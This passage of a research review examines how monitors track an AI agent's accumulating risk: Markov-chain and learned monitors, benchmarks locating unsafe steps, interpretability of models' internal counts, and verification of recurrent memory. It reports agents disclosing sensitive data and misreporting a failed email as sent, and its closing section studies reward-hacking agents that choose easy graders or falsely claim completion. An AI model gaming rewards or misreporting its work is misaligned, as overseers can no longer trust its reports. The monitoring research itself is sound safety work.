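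*SafetyDrift* describes an agent's state with three facts: the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels, called safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The probabilities of moving between levels came from 285 recorded runs. At the mild level, an agent had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of committing a violation. An agent at the elevated level had a 7% chance of a violation at the next step. The chance of a violation within two steps, starting from mild, is therefore:

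0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

Repeating the calculation gives the probability of a violation within any number of steps. These are called absorption probabilities because a violation is an absorbing state, one that the chain never leaves. The monitor computes them in advance, so it only has to look them up while the agent runs.

The probabilities varied greatly by type of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, the chance was below 5% from any level. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each type of task. In 72 test runs, it flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the other 34. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of the violations, with false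 alarms in 38% of the harmless runs. Showing it the three most recent actions increased these figures to 58% and 47%.

However, the type of task alone predicts violations almost as well. In the full set of 357 runs, 180 of the 200 communication and data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 others. Flagging all 200 of those runs, without looking at any actions, would catch 97% of the violations and raise false alarms in 12% of the harmless runs. The reported detection rate is therefore very weak evidence that tracking the agent's state helps.

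The labels are also crude, because any run in which an agent accessed sensitive data and then sent an email counted as a violation, whatever the email said. The state records the highest level reached and not a sum, so it would be the same after ten small disclosures as after one and could not enforce the hospital's limit.

*SafetyDrift* also concludes that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation. This follows from its model, in which every level has some chance of leading to a violation, directly or through other levels, and no state represents finishing the task. Real agents finish tasks, and nearly half of the recorded runs ended without a violation.

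### Putting time into the state

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, but experts choose the yes-or-no facts that make up the state. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The monitor calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. In one example, the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the prompt for the robot's language model.

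The experts' choice of facts limits what the monitor can predict. Suppose, as in the paper's kitchen example, that the robot may spend at most 10 minutes away from a lit stove. "Stove on, robot outside" describes the situation both after one minute and after nine, although the danger is much greater after nine.

To monitor traffic rules with time limits, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a countdown to the state. When a light turns green and the road ahead is clear, a car has 10 seconds, counted as 100 ticks, to start moving. The monitor counts down the ticks and reports a violation if they run out before the car moves. This is state augmentation applied to the overseer's model instead of the agent's.

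In tests across seven driving scenarios, the monitor always gave a warning before the violation, but some warnings were much more useful than others. At a threshold that raised no false alarms, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario. At the strictest threshold, it ranged from 0.77 to 38.66 seconds.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues prove that a chain learned from enough runs will probably give nearly correct probabilities, but they used only 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than the proof requires, so these results aren't guaranteed. The driving software also wasn't a language model. In separate tests with language-model agents doing household tasks, adding warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of normal task completion. Stopping the agents reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but they completed fewer tasks.

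A monitor can also make predictions without learning a chain. Alamdari and colleagues repeatedly sampled the agent's possible next three steps and checked each sample against the rewritten rules. When a violation looked likely, they reminded the agent of the rule, chose the safest of several possible outputs, or used an output from a model instructed only to follow the rules. For every agent and setting they tested, at least one of these interventions reduced violations. This approach keeps the exact state of each rule but requires extra model calls at every step.

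### Learning the state from a second model

Sometimes nobody can specify which facts belong in the state. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, the observer, to read the trace as it grows. At each step, the system compares the observer's activations with eight patterns it has learned. Another network updates a running summary after every step and estimates the probability that the run will end up unsafe. Because the activations come from the observer, the auditor doesn't need access to the agent's own network.

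The training data had a safe or unsafe label for each complete run, but no labels for individual steps. For safe runs, training pushed the score down at every step. For unsafe runs, it pushed the score up more strongly at later steps and rewarded the system for scoring later steps higher than earlier ones. A rising score is therefore partly a result of the training, so it isn't independent evidence that risk was building up.

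One version of TRACES correctly classified 85.5% of complete runs in ATBench, a collection of agent runs with safety labels. Li and colleagues also scored how well each auditor separated safe from unsafe runs before the runs ended, and the best version of TRACES scored 82.2 out of 100, compared with 62.9 for the best alternative. But the two versions of TRACES raised a warning before the end in only 41% and 48% of the unsafe runs.

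The running summary appears to improve detection. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a system that scored the steps separately and combined the highest scores, the share of unsafe runs detected fell from 92% to 62%.

TRACES outputs a probability, not a total, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that an agent has used 8 of its 10 points. The score also depends on what unsafe runs looked like in the training data. The pattern most strongly linked to unsafe runs was an agent receiving irrelevant web pages and continuing anyway. This may be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't establish that the agent broke a particular rule.

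The estimates were also less accurate on unfamiliar data. A version trained on ATBench classified 69% of runs correctly on one other benchmark and 77% on another, compared with 82% and 95% for versions trained on those benchmarks. If an organisation has a written limit and can assign a risk value to each step, adding up the values is a much more direct way to check whether a run stayed within the limit. TRACES is more useful for risks that people can recognise but can't write down as a rule.

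### Finding the step where the risk entered

An auditor who knows that a run was unsafe may still not know where it went wrong. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, tested this with 596 agent runs averaging 24 steps. Nobody attacked the agents, and all the failures came from their own mistakes. In some runs, the agent failed to keep track of the state, such as when it told a user that an email had been sent after the email tool reported an error.

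Most of the unsafe runs began as safe ones. Wang and colleagues used a model to insert one to three errors into each and rewrite the run around them, then kept only the runs that all three human reviewers accepted. The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 and trained human evaluators did on the artificial runs. The scores account for both missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. A predicted step counted as correct if it was within three steps of the real one.

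| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run was safe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and choose among 5 types of error | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Find them and choose among 12 subtypes | 36.1 | 73.2 |

The human scores may be somewhat too high, because the benchmark includes only runs on which the reviewers agreed. Still, the model's score fell much further than the human scores when the task was to find the risky steps. Giving models more time to reason didn't consistently help.

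Incomplete runs were harder to judge too. When Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe run off just after its first risky action, the best model scored only 64.4 at separating the unsafe partial runs from safe ones, and most of the general-purpose models called too many of the unsafe ones safe. The rest of a run can contain clues about an earlier mistake, so an auditor that succeeds on complete runs might not have noticed the problem in time.

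These scores are much lower than the 96% that Cong and colleagues reported, but the tasks are different. Their auditor was given the action to judge and the policies that applied, whereas the *HINTBench* models had to search the whole run for an unknown number of mistakes.

A numerical risk budget makes an error easier to locate if the auditor recalculates the total after every answer. Suppose the hospital agent's memory file showed totals of 3, 5 and 5 after its first three answers, and the auditor calculates 3, 5 and 7. The agent failed to record 2 points for the third answer. To find this error, the auditor needs the agent's tally as it stood after each answer, because the final totals would show only that 2 points were missing.

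## Do language models keep an accurate running total?

If an agent writes nothing down, any running total can exist only inside the language model. The model may not keep one, and if it does, the total may be wrong or may not affect the agent's decisions.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token.

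A researcher could train a probe to predict the risk total from the hospital agent's activations, using conversations where the total is known. If the probe is accurate on new conversations, the activations contain information about the total. But the probe might be relying on the length of the conversation, since longer conversations tend to have higher totals. The network could also compute the total without using it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) notes that probing can reveal what information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

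A researcher can test whether an agent uses a running total by running it on one conversation with a total of 2 and another with a total of 8, then copying some activations from the second run into the first. If the agent now refuses a 3-point answer, its decision depends on something in the copied activations. If it still gives the answer, the result is less clear, because the researcher may have copied activations at the wrong layer or for too few tokens.

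### Counting identical items

Counting is the simplest test of a running total. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 language models strings such as "a, a, a, a", starting with one item and adding one each time, and asked how many a's there were. The models had no tools, so they couldn't write a program to count. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not.

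The median counting capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Across release years, the typical amount of text models accept grew about 80-fold, while the median counting capacity grew only 1.6-fold. Over three successive releases of Claude Opus, counting capacity fell from 622 items to 133.

A typical model gave almost every count correctly up to its capacity, then its accuracy fell abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% as the string grew by about a tenth. For a capacity of 50, that is about five items, so perfect accuracy at 40 items is little evidence of accuracy at 60. Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, and some were off by exactly 100. Capacity also depended on the format. One model could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did.

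Written reasoning didn't help on the whole. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model produced 224 times as much output with reasoning on. Some models hit the output limit, but quadrupling it raised the median gain to only one item.

They attribute this to the items being identical, so a model that writes "40 so far" partway through can't tell from the string where to resume. Many models instead wrote out their own numbered copy of the string, but the copy ended in the wrong place. The written reasoning was also a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. One model abandoned its tally at 93 and then wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was the correct number.

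### Totals that a model can write down

Models can keep a total for much longer when each step is different. Dai and Fan tested three models on two tasks. In one, the models got a starting number and a list of amounts to add or subtract in order. In the other, they followed chains of words in which each word pointed to the next. Because every line is distinct, a model can write down its place and the total so far. The table shows how far each model got in tests of up to 320 steps.

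| Model | Identical items | Links in a chain | Updates to a running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 299 | at least 320 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 115 | at least 320 | at least 320 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | at least 320 | 276 |

Two of the models could keep a running total over about three times as many steps as the number of identical items they could count. Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse on the running total than on counting, and three models are a small sample. These figures mark the point where a model starts to fail more than half the time, which is a low standard for a safety limit. GPT-5.6 Terra got about one running total in 20 wrong even within the range it handled well.

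An agent also has to keep its tally while doing other work. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 95 on average when it only had to count, but to 63 when it also had to follow a chain of words. It followed the chain correctly every time. Most other combinations of tasks had little clear effect.

Language models can also make mistakes when they only have to copy. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a string of identical items into a tool call, without counting anything. One model's copies were exact up to 420 items and the other's up to 448. Beyond that, one model left out blocks of items and the other added items. An agent that keeps its record by copying long repetitive data could corrupt the record in the same way, without any error message.

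### Finding the count inside the network

Dai and Fan then examined the activations of six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In every model, probes could read the count at all four depths tested. The readings were most precise in the early layers, where rounding them to the nearest whole number gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. By the last layer, this figure had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

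Next, they shifted the activations at the final token, from which the model produces its answer, in the direction that the probe associated with a higher or lower count. The answer almost never changed. It did change when they replaced all of the final layer's activations at that token with those from a run with a different count. The final token's activations therefore contain the answer, but not in the form that the probe reads. An auditor who stopped after the successful probe would have wrongly thought that the number it read controlled the answer.

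Edits to earlier tokens had more effect. When Dai and Fan shifted the model's internal count at every item, around the middle layers, the answer changed in three of the six models. Shifting the count by eight changed the answer by about two to four, while random changes of the same size usually had much less effect. The answer didn't change in the other three models, so the evidence that they use this count is only correlational.

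In a further experiment, researchers replaced the activations of a few recent items. Suppose a model has read 30 a's, and they overwrite the activations of the last eight with those from the end of a string of 40. The text still contains 30 a's. The researchers then add five more and ask for the count. The model should answer 35 if it counts the a's in the text, or 45 if it continues from the replaced activations.

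In gpt-oss-20b, the answer exactly matched the count encoded in the substituted activations in 10 of 13 tests. The same kind of edit worked in 9 of 20 tests with Gemma 4 26B, which needed a window of 12 items, and in 7 of 18 with gpt-oss-120b. Writing a model's own activations back in changed nothing. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing only one, two or four items also had no effect, so this count is spread over several recent tokens rather than stored in one place.

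Beyond a model's counting capacity, the probes could no longer recover the exact count, so the model wasn't simply failing to report a count that they could find. In the early layers of five models, the probes' estimate rose by only about 0.3 to 0.5 for each additional item. In the last layer of all six models, the estimate fell as the true count rose.

When the a's were scattered among other symbols, the six models answered correctly only 10% to 48% of the time, even at counts far below their usual capacity. This is closer to an agent's situation, where the steps that add risk are scattered among harmless ones.

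### A count stored on a curve

Some counts inside a network control what the model does. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly released Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to track how many characters it has used on the current line.

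In one example, each line can hold about 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The word "tin" fits because it brings the line to 46, counting the space before it. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line. The hospital agent makes the same kind of decision when it checks whether a 3-point answer fits into the remaining budget.

The count lies on a curve, or one-dimensional manifold, inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at each line position from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. Within those dimensions, the positions formed a twisting curve. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without wasting a separate dimension on each one, whereas a straight line would have crowded them together.

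The model uses the curve in several steps:

1. Early layers add up the lengths of the tokens to find the position in the line.
2. Attention heads, the parts of the network that bring together information from different tokens, rotate this curve to compare it with a similar curve for the line's width. This gives an estimate of the characters remaining.
3. Later layers combine that estimate with the length of the next word, in a form that lets a simple boundary separate words that fit from words that don't.

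Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions damaged the model's predictions of line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average for another count, they could change whether the model broke the line. The count wasn't exact, since probes trained to read it were typically off by about five characters. The researchers also found that some character sequences disrupt the mechanism, so the content of the text can make the count wrong.

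When a model represents a count along a curve in its activations, a simple probe can read the count quite well, but editing it is harder. Someone's height on a spiral staircase shows how far they have climbed, but moving them straight up would take them off the stairs. Editing the activations in one straight direction can likewise produce activations the network never normally has, so the edit may fail even when the network uses the count. This may not explain why Dai and Fan's edits at the final token failed, because rotating a repeating component of the count there also failed.

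### Tracking an arrangement

To follow some history-dependent rules, an agent must track more than a number. For example, it may have to know which of several files is the approved version after people have renamed and replaced them. Researchers study a simple form of this problem with permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. The model reads a series of rearrangements and has to give the resulting order after each one.

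Li and colleagues trained small language models on series of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and found evidence of two mechanisms. Some models combined neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, doubling the length at each layer, so seven doublings are enough to cover 128 moves. Other models first computed whether the combined rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce, which rules out half of the possible orders. They then used a similar process of combining moves to select from the rest.

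Neither mechanism updates the arrangement one move at a time. If a network added up the hospital's points in the same way, it would get the total after eight answers by adding a subtotal for answers 1 to 4 to a subtotal for answers 5 to 8. Editing its total after the seventh answer might then have no effect on its total after the eighth. An auditor who looked only for a counter that goes up after every answer could miss a working tally.

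The models were accurate up to about the length of the series they had trained on, and beyond that their accuracy dropped sharply. Models with the odd-or-even mechanism could still identify whether the order was odd or even after they had lost the exact order. The same kind of model trained on the same examples in a different sequence could develop a different mechanism, so a finding about one model may not hold for a retrained version.

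A model can also permanently track a coarser state than the true one. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained networks on a set of 12 rearrangements of four objects. The set divides into three classes of four, called cosets, and each move takes every member of a class to the same new class. After the first few moves, one model identified the correct class 99.96% of the time but the exact arrangement only 24.98% of the time, no better than guessing among the four members of the class.

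The models had lost track of the order of the moves. Once the series was too long for them to follow exactly, shuffling the earlier moves made little difference to their predictions. Zhang and Li proved that if the moves are random and a model ignores their order, its best possible accuracy approaches one divided by the number of arrangements in each class as the series gets longer. That limit is one in four here. More training didn't necessarily fix the problem. After five million updates, a model trained on a task with 24 arrangements could reliably follow only the first nine moves.

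The same kind of model tracked the exact state 99.26% of the time on a task where order made no difference, equivalent to adding numbers on an eight-hour clock. The hospital's points also give the same total in any order, so this particular failure needn't affect them. The failure would matter for a rule that approval must come before publication, or for a total that decays over time.

Li and colleagues trained their models for the task, as did Zhang and Li. Dai and Fan tested an existing general-purpose model, Gemma 4 26B, on objects that swapped places. They left the text unchanged but altered the model's activations for the second of two swaps to match a history with a different first swap. The model gave the location from the other history in 28% to 59% of cases, compared with 13% to 39% when they wrote its own activations back. Yet when asked what the first swap was, it always reported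 the one in the text. An agent might therefore quote its record correctly while acting on an internal state that doesn't match it.

Written reasoning largely removed this effect. The model went through the swaps again and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 cases where the edit had previously misled it. It could recover the location because the text contained everything needed to work it out again.

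### When the count is readable but the answer is wrong

In some experiments, the count a probe reads from a model is more accurate than the model's answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on counting how many times a letter appears in a word. The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and most models did little better. Probes at the last token of the word were more than 80% accurate in most layers, including when the model's answer was wrong.

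They traced part of the problem to the last layers. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", and its last two layers moved probability towards that answer and away from the correct one. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions had similar problems. But the network may have learned letter counts as facts about words or their pieces, so these results aren't strong evidence about a total that builds up over many steps.

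Video provides a test that does extend over time. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) asked models to count repeated actions, such as exercises, in clips with 1 to 20 repetitions. They trained probes on the final-layer activations of the two best general-purpose models. The table shows the average error of the models' answers and of the probes for clips with 14 to 20 repetitions.

| Model | Error in the model's answer | Error in the probe's reading |
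|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 6.35 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.43 | 3.54 |

The models' answers clustered on a few numbers. Khoshnoodi and Bargal conclude that the models represent the count but don't report it reliably. They showed that clip length could not fully explain the probes' success, and that probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

In a second set of clips, a simple shape changed repeatedly on a plain background. The probes' estimates were within one of the correct count more than 90% of the time, but this is limited evidence that the models keep a tally. Every clip lasted four seconds, so a faster change always meant a higher count. Qwen3-VL also received only 16 frames from each clip, too few to show 20 repetitions separately. The probe had probably learned to recognise the pattern each speed produces in the frames. Khoshnoodi and Bargal didn't run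 interventions, which could have tested whether the models use the information the probes read.

A monitor built on the model's activations might still give a better estimate than the model's own answer. But each of these probes was trained on examples with known counts, so the hospital would need similar examples with known risk totals to train one.

### Forecasting the rest of the budget

An agent with an exact count of what it has used can still misjudge how much more it will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* by recording agents as they worked on box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed the start of each run to the same model, told it how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or report that the task was impossible within the budget.

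In all four settings, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The best combination of model and setting gave a range containing the true remaining cost only about half the time.

Agents that were better at the tasks weren't reliably better at forecasting. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and the quality of the estimates, but they give this figure for different measures of quality in different parts of the paper, so it is only rough evidence that the link is weak.

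The forecasts were still useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model forecast that it could not succeed would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

*BAGEN* gives models the amount already spent and tests how well they forecast what they still need, so it doesn't test whether they can keep a tally. An agent needs this forecast when it has to reserve part of its budget. Suppose the hospital agent has used 6 points and must finish a study that needs 5 more. If it expects to need only 3, it will begin work that it can't complete within the limit, even though its tally is right.

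### From counting to risk totals

The hospital's limit of 10 points is well within the range most of these models can count. A research group reaches it after at most ten answers that add risk, and the median counting capacity was 50. Each answer is also different, so the agent can write down a new total after each one and later check which answers it has included. An agent that takes thousands of small, similar steps has a much harder task, unless something outside the model keeps count.

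However, the hospital agent also has to decide how many points an answer adds. In the counting test every a adds one, and in the running-total test the amounts were already written down. A model that adds perfectly could still fail to notice that counts of 41 and 42 together reveal a diagnosis. A total of 8 points might also be no trouble for a model that loses count after 60 a's.

Some evidence suggests that counting matters for longer tasks. Dai and Fan compared models' counting capacity with the length of tasks they can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Across 24 models, the two were strongly correlated after accounting for general ability (partial correlation 0.74). Dai and Fan found this by screening 66 benchmarks, but it remained significant after they corrected for that. They don't claim that an agent needs to count well to do long tasks.

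Most of these experiments also require the model to report a number or an arrangement, while a risk limit requires it to refuse. The line-break study is the closest to a real limit, because the count determines what the model does next. But language models' training data contains enormous amounts of text with line breaks, and probably very little in which someone adds up disclosure points and stops at 10.

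Researchers could test a risk total directly by taking a conversation in which the hospital agent has used 8 points and replacing some of its activations with those from a conversation at 2 points, leaving the text unchanged. If the agent then gave a 3-point answer it would otherwise have refused, that would show that those activations influence its decision. Researchers would need to repeat the test with written reasoning switched on, because the agent might add up the points again from the text and refuse. Its behaviour would then depend mainly on the written record, and an error there could cause a wrong decision even if the network's internal total was correct.

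## Can memory that is not written in words be checked?

An ordinary language model that loses count can add up the hospital's points again as long as the whole conversation is still in its context. Some agents can't do this. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one input at a time and keeps only a list of numbers, its memory vector, which it updates at each step. Some newer language models do part of their reasoning in a similar way, called latent reasoning, by feeding vectors back into themselves instead of writing words. Any tally such an agent keeps is somewhere in those numbers, and an auditor can't read it directly.

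### Turning the memory into a table

A memory vector can take an enormous number of values, but the hospital's limit needs only 11 memory states. An auditor could therefore try to replace the network with a much smaller machine and check that. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, did this for agents that can't see everything relevant to their decisions (POMDPs are decision problems of this kind). They extracted a finite-state controller, which has a fixed set of memory states and a table of what to do in each. The method has five steps:

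1. Add a small network that compresses each memory vector into a few numbers and rounds each of them to −1, 0 or 1. Vectors that round to the same numbers count as one memory state.
2. Run the agent many times in a model of its environment. At each step, record the memory state, the action, the next observation and the next memory state.
3. Build a table from these records that gives the next memory state for each combination of state, action and observation. Add the network's probability of taking each action.
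4. Combine the table with the model of the environment. A model checker then calculates the probability that the agent will satisfy the rule.
5. If that probability is too low, examine the choices that lead to failure. If they are nearly random, train the network on more examples that start from those situations. If they are definite but wrong, allow more memory states and extract the controller again.

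Rounding can leave the controller with too few memory states. Two rounded numbers give only 9, so at least two of the hospital's 11 totals would have to share a state, and the controller would make mistakes even if the network counted perfectly. Three rounded numbers give 27 states, which is enough.

In a small example, an agent can't tell three positions apart and must reach its goal with at least 90% probability. A controller with one memory state always goes up and succeeds in a third of runs. Its choices are definite, so the method adds a second memory state. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

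The method also worked on larger navigation problems. In one with 160,000 states, a controller with 9 memory states reached its target safely with probability 0.98, while an established tool ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. Carr and colleagues report results within 2% of the optimum, but their figures support this only for the smaller problems. Another tool found near-optimal solutions to six problems, and in two of those their controller's cost was 9% to 10% higher.

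The model checker's guarantee applies to the controller, not to the network it came from. This is enough if the controller replaces the network. An auditor checking a network that is already in use has weaker evidence, because the network may respond differently to two vectors that the table treats as the same. The table also has no entries for transitions that never occurred in the simulated runs.

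### Sampling the memory instead

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that the work of extracting a controller grows exponentially with the size of the memory vector. For example, rounding each number in a 32-number vector to one of three values would give about 1.9 million billion states. Carr and colleagues avoid this by compressing the vector first, and none of their controllers needed more than 16 states. But compression works only if a few states are enough, and the rule about contacting each of 20 clients at most once needs more than a million states.

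An exact answer is also hard to compute in principle. Marzari and Marchesini prove that finding the exact share of possible memory vectors that lead to a forbidden action is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a large logic puzzle, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Their alternative, RNN-ProVe, estimates that share by sampling. During training, it records the agent's memory vector in each situation, and a classifier learns which vectors can occur in which situations. The auditor then chooses a situation, generates random vectors and discards those the classifier rejects. The auditor gives each remaining vector to the policy and counts how often the policy chooses the forbidden action.

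In the hospital, the situation could be a 3-point request when the total is 8. The recorded situations would have to include the true total, because otherwise the classifier would also accept vectors from conversations with a total of 2, where answering is correct.

The margin of error is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, an allowance for uncertainty in that measurement, and an allowance for sampling. Each allowance requires a minimum number of samples:

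samples needed = ln(2 / chance of failure) / (2 × allowance²)

If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time and each of the two allowances is 2 percentage points, the total margin is 5 points. For 99.9% confidence overall, each allowance can have at most a 0.05% chance of failing, which requires about 10,400 samples for each.

The table shows how often agents in three grid worlds would choose an action leading to a collision, according to three methods. The samples for RNN-ProVe came from a million random vectors.

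| Grid and size of memory vector | Slower exhaustive method | RNN-ProVe | Random vectors without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, 4 numbers | 1.44% in 223 seconds | 1.42% in 0.03 seconds | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8, 8 numbers | 13.01% in 1,051 seconds | 13.37% in 0.02 seconds | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16, 12 numbers | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% in 0.02 seconds | 4.94% |

The last column shows why the classifier is necessary. Most random vectors can never occur, and the policy's response to them is little evidence of how it really behaves. The close agreement in the first row is good evidence for RNN-ProVe, because the exhaustive method had exact information about which vectors can occur. In the second row, the exhaustive method used the same classifier as RNN-ProVe, so both could share the classifier's mistakes.

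The guarantee is too loose for a strict limit. In the largest grid, the estimate of 0.79% has a margin of 2.61 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%. More samples would help only a little, because the margin includes the classifier's error rate of 1.64%. The theorem also expresses the error as a share of all memory vectors, while the reported percentages are shares of those that passed the classifier, roughly one in eight here. An error of 1 point on the first scale could therefore be about 8 points on the second.

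The 13% is also a share of memory vectors, not of runs, so a vector that occurs daily counts the same as one that almost never occurs. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that rare violations require very large samples. They tested memory vectors of up to 32 numbers, whereas even small language models use vectors with more than a thousand.

### Training the memory with audit answers

An organisation that trains its own agent can also try to make the memory track the right facts from the start. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) compares two kinds of evidence for this. An outcome check shows after the task whether the agent's decision was right, while an audit shows the hidden facts the decision depended on.

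In the main experiments, an agent sees early clues about hidden facts, waits, and then chooses between two actions. Each fact is either +1 or −1, and the right action depends on their product, so a mistake about one fact reverses the answer. If there are four facts and each clue is right 80% of the time, the product of the four clues is right only about 56% of the time, and no smaller group of clues predicts the outcome. An outcome check is therefore a weak guide to which clues to remember. An audit reveals the facts separately, so the agent can compare each one with the clue about it.

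Wang proves that the number of training runs needed to learn from outcomes alone grows in proportion to 1/γ^(2k), where k is the number of facts and γ is the correlation between a clue and its fact (0.6 for a clue that is right 80% of the time). With audits, the main term is 1/γ², however many facts there are. In simulations with 32 clues, going from one fact to four increased the typical number of training runs from 477 to 21,176 with outcome checks and from 478 to 598 with audits. Auditing one fact took a tenth of the resources of an outcome check, so with four facts, learning from outcomes took 87 times the resources of learning from audits.

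This comparison applies to finding the exact best policy. If an organisation would accept a policy that falls short of the best by a small fixed amount, the advantage disappears when there are many facts, because even the best policy is then barely better than guessing.

Wang then trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning. Extra outputs predicted the hidden facts from the memory vector. Audits in a quarter of the training runs corrected those predictions at every step, which changed the memory itself. The comparison agents spent the same amount on additional outcome checks. The table shows each agent's regret, or how far its average result fell short of the best possible policy's.

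| Task | Outcome checks only | Outcome checks and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts | 0.320 | 0.000 |
| Three facts | 0.256 | 0.066 |
| Longer delay before the decision | 0.320 | 0.003 |
| One audit allowed before the decision | 0.250 | 0.035 |

The figures in the middle column are what an agent would get if it remembered none of the clues. Checking the outcome of every run, at five to six times the cost, didn't improve these figures. Probes support the explanation that these agents didn't remember the clues. The probes recovered the combination of clues the agent needed almost perfectly from the memory of the audit-trained agents, but did only about as well as guessing when applied to the other agents.

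Wang also trained the same kind of network without reinforcement learning, using either audit answers or outcomes as labels. With two or three facts, the network trained on audits solved all ten test worlds and the one trained on outcomes solved none. With the longer delay, both failed. This training corrected the network only at the decision, 48 steps after the clues, whereas the reinforcement-learning version had corrected the memory at every step.

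The advantage carried over to a small language model. With three facts, the model solved eight of ten worlds with audits and none without them. The advantage was much less clear in a grid world where the agent also had to find the clues. Audit-trained agents solved five of ten worlds in each of two tasks, while agents trained on outcomes solved two in the first task and six in the second. The differences in regret weren't statistically significant.

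These tasks are also unusually well suited to audits. It is hard to tell from a product what each fact contributed, but each extra point in the hospital's total makes a violation more likely, so an agent can learn something about the total from outcomes alone. The hospital could still use the idea with little extra work, because it knows the true total in simulated conversations and could correct the agent's predicted total after every answer.

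However, correct memory would not be enough. When Wang combined audits with a misleading reward and no outcome checks, the agents followed the reward. Similarly, a hospital could train an agent to keep an accurate tally and find that it still ignores the limit.

### Predicting the next risky step

An overseer with access to an agent's activations may want to stop a bad action before it happens. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tested this for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the measure of success instead of doing the task. The agents played a text-based household game with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. They were ordinary language-model agents that reasoned in text, but a monitor scored their activations for signs of reward hacking.

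The researchers trained several versions of a Qwen model on different mixtures of harmless and reward-hacking examples. The version with the highest average score was not the one that took the most shortcuts:

| Training examples | Average activation score | Share of actions that were shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Half reward hacking | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Reward hacking only | 0.966 | 1.9% |

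Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a general tendency that leads to a risky action only in some situations. For example, an agent can't choose an easy grader if none is available. They therefore also gave the monitor the model's uncertainty about its next word and the decision context, including the step number, the previous action and whether shortcuts were available.

This helped with the broad category of bad next actions, which also included invalid moves and moves that undid progress. The monitor's average precision was 0.020 above chance with the activation score alone, 0.102 with uncertainty alone and 0.164 with all inputs. When the monitor flagged the riskiest fifth of steps, the activation score alone caught 20% of the bad actions, the same as random flagging would. The full monitor caught 31%, and the most that flagging a fifth of steps could catch was 38%.

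Context added almost nothing for explicit shortcuts. The improvement over chance was 0.109 with the activation score alone and 0.111 with the full monitor, which caught fewer of the shortcuts (60% compared with 68%). These figures are less certain because shortcuts followed only 184 of the 7,322 steps. The best combination by average precision was the activation score with uncertainty, at 0.131.

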